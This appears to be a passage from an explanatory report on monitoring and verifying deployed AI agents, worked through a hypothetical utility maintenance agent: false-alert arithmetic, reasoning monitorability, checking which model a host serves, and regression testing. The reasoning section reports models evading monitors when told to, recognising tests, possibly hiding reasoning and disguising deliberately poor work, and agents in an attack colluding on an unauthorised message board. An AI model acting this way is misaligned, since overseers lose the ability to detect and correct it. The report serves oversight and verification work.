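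Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish results for their monitors, mostly from tests with staged misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman found no shared test or set-up for comparing different developers' monitors.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the power company's agent makes 20,000 calls a day, of which 2 on average are harmful. The company installs a monitor that catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

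- Real alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day
- False alerts: 19,998 × 0.005 = about 100 a day

The company therefore gets about 102 alerts a day, of which about 2 are real. More than 98% of the alerts are false, even though the monitor classifies about 99.5% of calls correctly, because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one. At five minutes each, a day's alerts would take one reviewer eight and a half hours.

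The general formula uses *h* for the number of harmful calls, *n* for harmless ones, *c* for the share of harmful calls caught and *f* for the share of harmless calls wrongly flagged:

share of alerts that are real = (*h* × *c*) ÷ (*h* × *c* + *n* × *f*)

The table changes one rate at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
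|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 102 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Catches 99% of harmful calls | 102 | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Catches 50% of harmful calls | 101 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless calls | 12 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls | 1,002 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| Agent makes 20 harmful calls a day | 119 | 19 | 16% |
| Agent makes 1 harmful call every 5 days | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

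Catching 99% of harmful calls instead of 95% barely changes the number of alerts, but it is still worthwhile because it cuts missed harmful calls from about 37 a year to 7. To increase the share of alerts that are real, the company has to reduce false alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 10,500.

If the agent becomes ten times safer, as in the last row, the reviewer still gets about 100 alerts a day, but only about one every five days is real. The reviewer might reasonably stop expecting real ones.

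This calculation also matters when interpreting published results. About half of the flags raised by the classifier in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* were correct, but the paper's published rates imply that the false claims it was looking for occurred in about 7% of runs. It wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the other runs. If it performed equally well on the maintenance agent's calls, it would raise more than 1,000 false alerts a day and catch between one and two harmful calls. The comparison is rough because the study judged whole runs rather than individual calls. The company could also choose a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more harmful calls.

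OpenAI summarises its monitors' performance with a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of misbehaviour caught by the share of good behaviour not flagged. The power company's monitor would score 0.945 out of 1. The score is useful for comparing monitors, but it doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is, so a deployer can't use it alone to estimate how many alerts to expect.

A second check on each alert can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose a slower model reads the 102 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 7 alerts a day would remain, and roughly one in four would be real. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated errors. In the false-success study, the scores of the classifier and the judging model were moderately correlated (0.41), though each caught some failures the other missed.

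The company would also struggle to check whether its monitor catches 95% of harmful calls. Only about one in 200,000 unflagged calls would be harmful, so people would have to read ten days of them to find one. A more practical method is to plant harmful calls in a copy of the system and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI validates its own monitor with artificial cases, and reports that the highest of its five severity levels has otherwise produced only false alarms. Planted cases test the monitor only on mistakes that the testers thought of, and it may do worse on others.

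### What practitioners told NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, investigated how organisations monitor AI systems and what makes this difficult. It held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the comments and findings into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to the maintenance agent.

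| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Does the system still work as intended? | How many closed repairs do crews later find unfinished? |
| **Operational** | Is the service consistent? | How often do tool calls fail or arrive late? |
| **Human factors** | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Do planners understand why the agent moved a job? |
| **Security** | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Do suppliers' emails contain instructions aimed at the agent? |
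| **Compliance** | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does the company keep the maintenance records its regulator requires? |
| **Large-scale impacts** | What does it do to society at large? | Do some districts now wait longer for repairs? |

The report collects what practitioners and researchers say, so it doesn't measure how common each problem is. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, often didn't know what to measure, and had no agreed plan for responding when a monitor finds something odd. The power company in the example could install the monitor and still have no standard for judging whether a 0.5% false-alarm rate is acceptable. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the study, lists how often to monitor among the open questions.

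Another barrier is that logs are split across many computers and suppliers. The five records of the transformer mistake are an easy case, because most of them belong to one company. If a cloud company hosts the model, a contractor runs the database and an equipment maker collects the sensor readings, somebody has to match entries from separate logs, whose clocks may not be synchronized. Participants also reported that staff use AI services through personal accounts, and the employer's logs don't record that use.

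Firms also share little of what they learn, and participants saw few incentives to report incidents. If another utility's agent had confused equipment numbers last month, the power company would probably not know. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to collect information on where organisations use models, what people do with them and what harm follows, and to link the three. The linked data might show that incidents at several utilities involve the same model, which no single utility could see.

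### Privacy and cost

A useful log of the maintenance agent would contain technicians' names, crews' movements and suppliers' emails. Removing the names may not make the log anonymous, because times and details of activity can still identify people. Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on sharing such logs without consent, and privacy promises to business customers that may prevent a developer from passing on what it knows.

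If a contract forbids a developer from storing a customer's requests, the developer can still run a monitor on each one as it arrives, provided the contract allows it. But it can't connect today's request with one from last week. A power company that signs such a contract should keep its own log, restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

Checking every step with a second model can also be expensive. Dubey says it costs more than running the agent itself. In the false-success study, a general-purpose model took about four seconds to make one judgment, while the classifier took roughly a thousandth of a second. At those speeds, judging 20,000 calls a day would take 22 hours of computing time with the general-purpose model and 24 seconds with the classifier. Participants in NIST's workshops said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

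The power company could save money by running cheap rules on everything and using the second model only when the agent closes a repair, places an order or sends out a crew. The agent mostly reads, so this might remove most of the cost. But the second model would miss some of the context. If it is given the closed repair order for transformer 41 but not the email about transformer 14, it cannot recognise the mistake.

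### Many agents acting together

Suppose the maintenance agent gets its stock figures from a warehouse agent and passes its schedule to a third agent that books crews. The warehouse agent reports that a fan is in stock when it isn't, the maintenance agent schedules the repair, and the third agent books a crew for a job that can't be done. Each agent's log shows a sensible response to the information that agent received. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that errors can spread this way, and that separate logs make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the outcome. Agents may also create other agents that the operator doesn't see.

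The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keeping a single log of all exchanges between agents. The company could also give each repair a reference number and require every agent to record it, so that an investigator can trace events from the fan's stock figure to the crew's wasted trip. These records cover only the channels the company knows about. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board.

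### How far to rely on written reasoning

Written reasoning can tell an investigator things that actions alone do not. If the agent wrote "the email says 41", it misread a number. If it wrote that closing more orders would improve its performance figures, the company has a different problem. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions that must hold for this kind of monitoring to work:

1. The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex tasks.
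2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects how the model actually reached its decision.
4. A monitor that reads the text catches harmful behaviour.
5. It catches more than a monitor that sees only the actions.

The first condition has weakened. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as before. When Astra does reason in writing, it also writes less, sometimes almost nothing.

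The readability of models' reasoning has held up somewhat better. Google DeepMind says that the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon is still legible, though the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors. But OpenAI recently published excerpts of its agents' reasoning with plain-language translations, presumably because readers would have struggled to understand the originals.

The third condition, which researchers call faithfulness, is the hardest to check. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Writing may also help the model compute an answer that the words don't describe, or the model may hide meaning in its choice of words. Each possibility requires a different test. To look for hidden meaning, researchers reword the reasoning while keeping its apparent sense and check whether the model then does worse. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra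 hides reasoning in this way.

For the last two conditions, OpenAI compared monitors that saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Access to the reasoning still helped substantially. But the monitor that saw only reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, and the monitor that saw both generally did worse too. Monitoring by actions alone improved, though OpenAI attributes part of the gain to quirks of the tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection in other tests, the model sometimes evaded its monitors, including the production system.

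OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor and that many highly destructive actions are visible without access to its reasoning. The first argument rests partly on tests that Astra may have recognised as tests. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra still received fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded those cases. The second argument is persuasive for an agent that deletes a database but less so for subtle misbehaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake.

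Developers could accidentally make matters worse by penalising a model in training for incriminating reasoning, since it may learn to leave out the evidence and continue the behaviour. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, and it is still investigating why the model has become better at controlling what it writes.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a measure for each of the five conditions and to let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five measures, but no single company has reported every one. Deployers are in a weaker position than those outsiders would be. If the power company receives only a summary of its agent's reasoning, it can't test whether the original reasoning was faithful, and a sensible-sounding summary doesn't prove that the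 agent closed the right order. The technician's email and the temperature of transformer 41 are better evidence because neither came from the model.

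## Checking which model is running

Suppose a regulator accepted the power company's maintenance agent because an outside laboratory had examined its model in March. In November an inspector asks whether the agent still runs the same model. The company can show an invoice and a settings page with the right model name, but the host chooses that name and could be running any model under it.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several open-weight models. The models often named their family and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also instruct a model to claim another identity, and this usually worked in the paper's tests.

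A host might switch models to save money, or because the one it is supposed to run is overloaded. It could use a smaller model or a quantized copy of that model. Quantization stores a model's weights (its parameters) with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. A quantized copy behaves much like the original but not identically.

### How often substitution happens

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They tested 24 of the models sold by three of these resellers, comparing their answers to carefully chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven failed this test, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini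 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that such a test gives evidence of which model is running but cannot prove it, and that it doesn't show the seller's intent. A power company would be unlikely to buy from these sellers, since anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17.

Mainstream hosts have a milder version of the problem. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that an earlier study tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the published weights. Quantization or different software could cause such differences without any fraud.

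A service can run the correct model and still produce faulty outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely words. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. An inspector therefore has to decide whether "the same model" means only the weights, or also their precision, the software that runs them and the settings for choosing words.

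The table compares five ways to check.

| Method | What the checker needs | Whom it must trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight fingerprint** | The model's files and the approved version's fingerprint | Whoever loads the model | Very low | Another model may be answering |
| **Output comparison** | Access to the service and a reference model | Whoever supplies the reference | Under a dollar for some tests | Misses small or rare changes |
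| **Hardware attestation** | A signed statement from the host's chips and a list of approved software | The chip's manufacturer | 3–15% of output speed in one test | Depends on the chip's security |
| **Re-running a sample** | Stored requests and answers, and a trusted copy of the model | Whoever keeps the records and runs the copy | Computing time for the sample | Honest results also differ slightly |
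| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The published fingerprint, the request, the answer and the proof | Nobody at the host, if the mathematics and software are sound | About 70 to 95 times ordinary computing | Too expensive for routine use |

### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the laboratory recorded the fingerprint in March, the inspector can compute it again in November and compare the two.

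This works well when the power company holds the weights, as it does with an open-weight model or a copy in a closed network. If the developer serves the model, only the developer can compute the fingerprint. The developer can publish this fingerprint without revealing the model, which is the first step of the scheme for auditing hosts in *IMMACULATE* (2026). Publishing it commits the developer to particular weights, and other methods can then test whether those weights produced the answers.

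A matching fingerprint shows which file is on the disk, but not that the host loaded that file or that the agent's requests reach it. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because a lightly quantized copy and a different model both fail the check. Somebody also has to record which fingerprint belongs to the approved version because, as Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample*, "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name". They recommend that the record also cover the software version, the rules for choosing words, and the program that splits text into tokens (the word fragments that models process).

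### Comparing outputs

A checker without access to the deployed weights can compare the service's answers with those of a reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe the basic test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The checker gives both the same prompts and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The checker then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random sets to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

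Large substitutions are fairly easy to detect this way, but quantization is much harder to detect. Earlier work had trained programs to tell different models apart by their writing, with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used the same approach to tell a model from its own quantized copy, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. Mixing in answers from the original model also hides a substitution. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantized copy, the test from *Model Equality Testing* did no better than chance.

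*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive test. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to make all of a host's answers more surprising or all of them less surprising. The test corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers took 10% of the answers from another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. In ordinary use, with an older release of the same model as the substitute, the detection rate rose from 19% when 5% of answers were substituted to 69% at 10% and 98% at 25%. But when the older release came from its developer's own platform, the test never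 detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. A power company that rents a closed model from a cloud company could compare it with the developer's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did with the resellers. If the power company doubts the developer, it may have only the outputs that the laboratory saved in March to compare against. Some hosts report the probability the model assigned to each word, which is stronger evidence than the words alone, but Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that did not report it in March 2025.

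*AgentProv* observes that a host's standing instructions to a model can change its writing enough for these tests to wrongly flag an honest host. For agents, it instead compares which tools the model chooses in prepared situations, and this distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its experiments. For the maintenance agent, the checker might present two work orders with similar numbers and record what the model tries to do next.

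Any of these tests can fail if the host recognises the test prompts and sends only those to the right model. A checker can make them harder to recognise by drawing them from the agent's ordinary work.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it has loaded. To cover a model, it can work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, designed never to leave it.
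2. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and that software takes a fingerprint of the weights.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints with its key.
4. The checker confirms the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones.

The model runs in a protected part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, that the host's own staff should not be able to read or alter. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection reduced the output of a small Llama model on one Hopper chip. The reduction was 15% when the chip handled a single request, but less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, as a busy commercial service would. A large model spread over many chips might give different results.

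The power company now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host's word. It also has to know what the approved software does, which is difficult if the host keeps the code secret. The statement covers only the machine that signed it, so the agent needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the host could show the inspector one machine and send the work to another. All of this requires the host to offer attestation.

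### Re-running a sample of outputs

If the company stores the agent's requests and answers, a checker can rerun a sample of the requests on a trusted copy of the approved model and compare the answers. The answers often differ even when the company did run the approved model, so the simplest test, requiring identical answers, would often wrongly fail it.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling.

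These differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change everything it writes afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, always taking the most likely word, and got 80 different outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, also taking the most likely word each time, and never got an exact match with their own copy of the model.

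Karvonen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by feeding the host's answer to the checker's copy of the model and checking which token the copy would have chosen at each point. Because the copy doesn't write its own answer, one different token can't throw off the rest. The host and checker also share a seed, the number that determines the "random" part of each choice. Under these conditions, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

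The method works less well when honest hosts use different equipment. For one of the three models in the study, results from a mixture of chips varied so much that the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a small change in the setting that controls randomness. The test could detect the change reliably when the checker used the same chips and software as the host. Using one popular program for running models instead of another changed the results about as much as mild quantization did. Karvonen and colleagues let users decide whether to accept such a difference.

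Software can also make results repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted a method that removes this variation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gives identical results only if the model, software and chip type all stay the same.

Checking the answers is often three to five times as fast as writing them because the copy of the model can process a whole text at once. But the checker needs both the records and the weights. A developer of a closed model would have to do the checking itself or trust an outsider with the weights, its most valuable property. If the contract forbids anyone to store the agent's requests, they can't be re-run for checking.

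The host also has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the checker will choose. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the host commits to a compact record of the model's internal activity. This slowed the service by 18.5% when it handled one request at a time, and by at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together.

#### How many outputs to check

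If a fraction *f* of outputs comes from another model and the checker picks *k* at random, the probability that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a fraction *f* of calls goes to a substitute model, each random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 200 of the maintenance agent's 20,000 daily calls (1%) go to a cheaper model, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

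| Share of outputs from another model | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 20,000 (one call a day) | about 60,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the rate of substitution and hardly at all on the total number of calls. Checking 300 outputs is therefore as informative for an agent that makes 20 million calls a day as for this one. These checks protect well against a host that regularly substitutes another model to save money, but poorly against someone who replaces a single important answer.

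The formula assumes that every check is correct. If checks detect only half of the substituted outputs, 300 checks will find one about 78% of the time, and the company needs about 600 to get back to 95%. If rounding differences cause a false alarm on one honest output in 200, an honest host will fail at least one of 300 checks about 78% of the time. This is why Karvonen and colleagues combine the evidence from many tokens and set a threshold, instead of treating one mismatch as proof.

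### Zero-knowledge proofs

A host can also prove that particular weights produced a particular answer. It writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations, publishes fingerprints of the weights and intermediate results, and shows that the equations hold at randomly chosen points. If the host had changed any step, the equations would almost certainly fail at those points. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. The checker doesn't need a copy of the model or have to trust the host's staff or chips.

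Until recently, cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations were far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, to prove one calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical for commercial services.

A year later, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports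 Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve still uses about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof system for models of about 30 billion parameters that handles up to 16,384 tokens at once. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If each of the maintenance agent's 20,000 daily calls were that long, proving them all would cost $1,280 a day, and proving a random 300 would cost about $19. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak the weights of a closed model, so Solberg recommends the system only for open-weight models.

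Both systems produce proofs for a modified version of the model that uses whole numbers, because rounding would make the equations ambiguous. The modified version behaves somewhat differently from the original. In *Sable*, the two versions had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched FlashProve's version at every token. A host that wants to attach a strict proof to its answers therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version, and the laboratory should test that version too.

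FlashProve has other limits that would matter to the power company. It accepts only 1,024 tokens, and a few emails and work orders could exceed that. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply, though an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Anthropic used software to verify the mathematical protocol, but that verification does not cover the fast program that customers would use to check proofs. The published fingerprint also has to be replaced after about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design without that limit. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and labels the code an unmaintained research project.

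A proof takes less computation if it covers only part of the model's calculation. Lim and Yong divided a model of 70 billion parameters into 163 pieces and proved five of them. These were the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161, so a single faulty piece in the middle had a 1.9% chance of being chosen. By the same formula as before, 160 independent audits would find that fault with 95% probability. A single audit took 21 minutes to prove and 46 seconds to check.

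### Verification between rival states

A power company can usually rely on a third party, such as a chip manufacturer or an outside laboratory, but two rival states that agree to deploy only models that have passed certain tests may have no third party they both trust. Neither wants to give the other its weights, and each has the money and skill to attack the verification equipment.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of AI chips. For declared uses, states must confirm that the models and outputs came from where their owners claim, and that the models pass the agreed tests. States must also confirm that no large data centre or collection of chips is undeclared. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a failure in one need not defeat the others.

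| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Some versions are common, but rivals would need designs they can both inspect |
| **Network taps** | Devices approved by both sides copy the data passing between chips | Proposal; suitable taps and methods of analysis need development |
| **Physical sensors** | Meters record power use and other signals, and inspectors compare them with the declared work | Proposal; needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure computers for the analysis |
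| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations confidentially | Close to ready, with uncertain results |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Used in other fields; depends on how well staff can lie |
| **National intelligence** | States gather evidence through spies, intercepted messages and computer intrusion | Exists, but other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

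Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been through formal peer review. Nobody has tested the six layers together. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so an open-weight model running on a few chips at a power company would be outside its scope.

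In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach similar conclusions about the technology. They doubt that attestation on existing chips is secure enough against a well-resourced state, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its attestations. Most of the methods they survey would need years of research. They are more hopeful about physical access, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

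One of their proposals resembles financial accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its owner declares how it used them, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If they can account for 7 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 would be enough to run about 280 chips all month. Those chips might be too few to train a very large model, but they could still run many copies of an existing one. The trusted computers would also have to be built first.

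A fingerprint or proof can confirm which model produced a declared output, but it can't reveal an undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, because relatively few companies make them and secret data centres may be hard to spot. Smuggling and chips sold before tracking began would leave gaps. They also suggest keeping a deployed model's weights inside a closely watched data centre so that every copy can be monitored, but this is impossible for an open-weight model.

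Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose secrets or concentrate power in whoever controls the monitoring equipment. They suggest that if the equipment can shut down chips, several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

### The same model can behave differently

Even perfect verification would tell the inspector only which model is running. The agent could be running the same weights that the laboratory examined in March, yet its behaviour could have drifted since then, so the inspector would also need behavioural tests to check that it still works safely. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about agreements between states. They argue that even if inspectors were sure they were testing the right model, the science of testing might be too immature to establish many of the properties they care about.

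A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that the approved model decided to close a work order, but not that it closed the right one.

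## Re-testing behaviour after updates and changes of use

The maintenance agent's behaviour depends on several things that people can change separately.

| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | A newer model replaces the one the laboratory examined | Developer or host |
| **Instructions** | A manager tells the agent to close old work orders promptly | Power company |
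| **Tools** | The purchasing system starts to accept bulk orders | Power company or its software supplier |
| **Data** | The company buys a neighbouring utility and adds its equipment records | Power company, suppliers, equipment makers |
| **Users** | Contractors begin to email the agent, as well as staff technicians | Power company |
| **Task** | The agent starts to plan emergency repairs during storms | Power company |

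A fingerprint of the weights would reveal a new model version but none of the other changes, some of which don't look like updates. The manager might not think to tell whoever approved the agent about one new sentence in its instructions, even though that sentence could lead the agent to close repairs nobody has done.

Drift can happen without anyone deciding to change anything. Winter brings faults that the agent rarely handled in summer, and technicians write shorter emails once they get used to it. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the unsolved problems of monitoring. Running the same test cases every month is a partial solution. If the scores fall, something inside the system has probably changed, such as the model or its instructions. If the scores hold steady but crews find more unfinished repairs, the work has probably changed, and the test cases no longer represent it.

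### Introducing a new version

Version pinning means asking the host for one dated version of a model instead of whichever is newest. It gives the power company time to test a new version before switching. But pinning also delays safety fixes, and the host may still change the software around the model.

A pinned version lasts only until the developer retires it. OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day*. Custom assistants built on those models would switch to GPT-5.2 automatically. The models stayed available for the time being to customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's.

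Before switching, the company can run regression tests, which check that a new version still handles cases with known right answers. The tests should include the mix-up between transformers 14 and 41 and every other mistake the company has found. Each case needs several runs. If a new version gets a case wrong 10% of the time, one run will probably miss the fault, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of revealing it. Regression tests are poor at finding new kinds of mistake, and a model may also detect that they are tests.

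The company can also run the new version beside the old one. Both receive the same emails and sensor readings, but only the old version's tool calls take effect. Staff review the cases where the two act differently. Some differences are due to chance, so the company should first compare the old version with itself. If two runs of the old version differ on 3 work orders in 100, a new version that differs on 4 in 100 may have changed very little. The method is harder to use with agents than with chatbots, because an agent's next step depends on the reply to its last tool call. Once the new version makes a different call, somebody has to simulate the reply.

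Finally, the company can give the new version a small share of the real work. If it gets 5% of the repair jobs, it will make about 1,000 tool calls a day. A badly faulty version that makes one harmful call in every 100 would then make about 10 on the first day, instead of the 200 it would make if it did all the jobs, and staff would have a good chance of noticing. A version only twice as harmful as the old one would make one harmful call every five days instead of every ten, and it could take months to tell the two apart.

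### The rule of three

The company may want to claim that a new version harms fewer than one call in 10,000. If the true rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing *n* calls without any harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

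*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to the maintenance agent and assumes that a person needs one minute to check each call.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for the agent to make the calls | Time for people to check them |
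|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 22 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.6 hours | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 days | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 days | 5,000 hours |

The rule applies only if no trial produces a harmful call. If one does, the company needs about 47,000 trials in total to support a rate below 1 in 10,000, and if two do, it needs about 63,000. An agent also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. Even an agent that makes 1 harmful call in 100,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 calls without a failure.

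A material update restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system. If staff check 200 calls a day, they need 150 days to reach 30,000. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates in the year or so since its launch. At that pace, staff would check about 14,000 calls between updates, enough to support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 4,700.

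Running the two versions side by side can save much of this work. If they act differently on 2% of calls, people need to read only about 600 of 30,000. If none of the new version's actions in those 600 is harmful, the update has added at most about 1 harmful call in 10,000 to the old version's rate. The company still needs good evidence about the old version and a program that reliably detects whether two actions are the same.

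### Why live traffic supplies fewer trials than it seems

Not every call made in ordinary use counts as a clean trial, because nobody knows the right answer for most of them at the time. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful calls, 30,000 calls that look clean are evidence that the rate of harmful calls is below 1 in 5,000, not below 1 in 10,000.

Calls within the same job also depend on one another. If each repair job takes 20 calls, 30,000 calls cover 1,500 jobs. In the extreme case, where one misread email spoils every call in a job, the company has only 1,500 independent trials and can rule out only rates above 1 in 500. For less extreme cases, statisticians often divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of calls in a job and *r* measures how strongly their results are correlated. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.1, the 30,000 calls count as roughly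 10,000 independent trials. Running the same 300 regression cases 100 times each has a similar problem.

Conditions also change, and a day and a half in June may include no ice, storms or new technicians. To get the same assurance about storms, the company needs 30,000 clean calls made during storms, and the developer may release another version before the company has collected them.

Suppliers' test results often leave out statistical uncertainty. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST article by Keller, Steed and Bergman, observes that some published results lack even error bars. A report of "no failures" means little unless the supplier also states how many trials it ran and how it chose them.

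### An update that OpenAI withdrew

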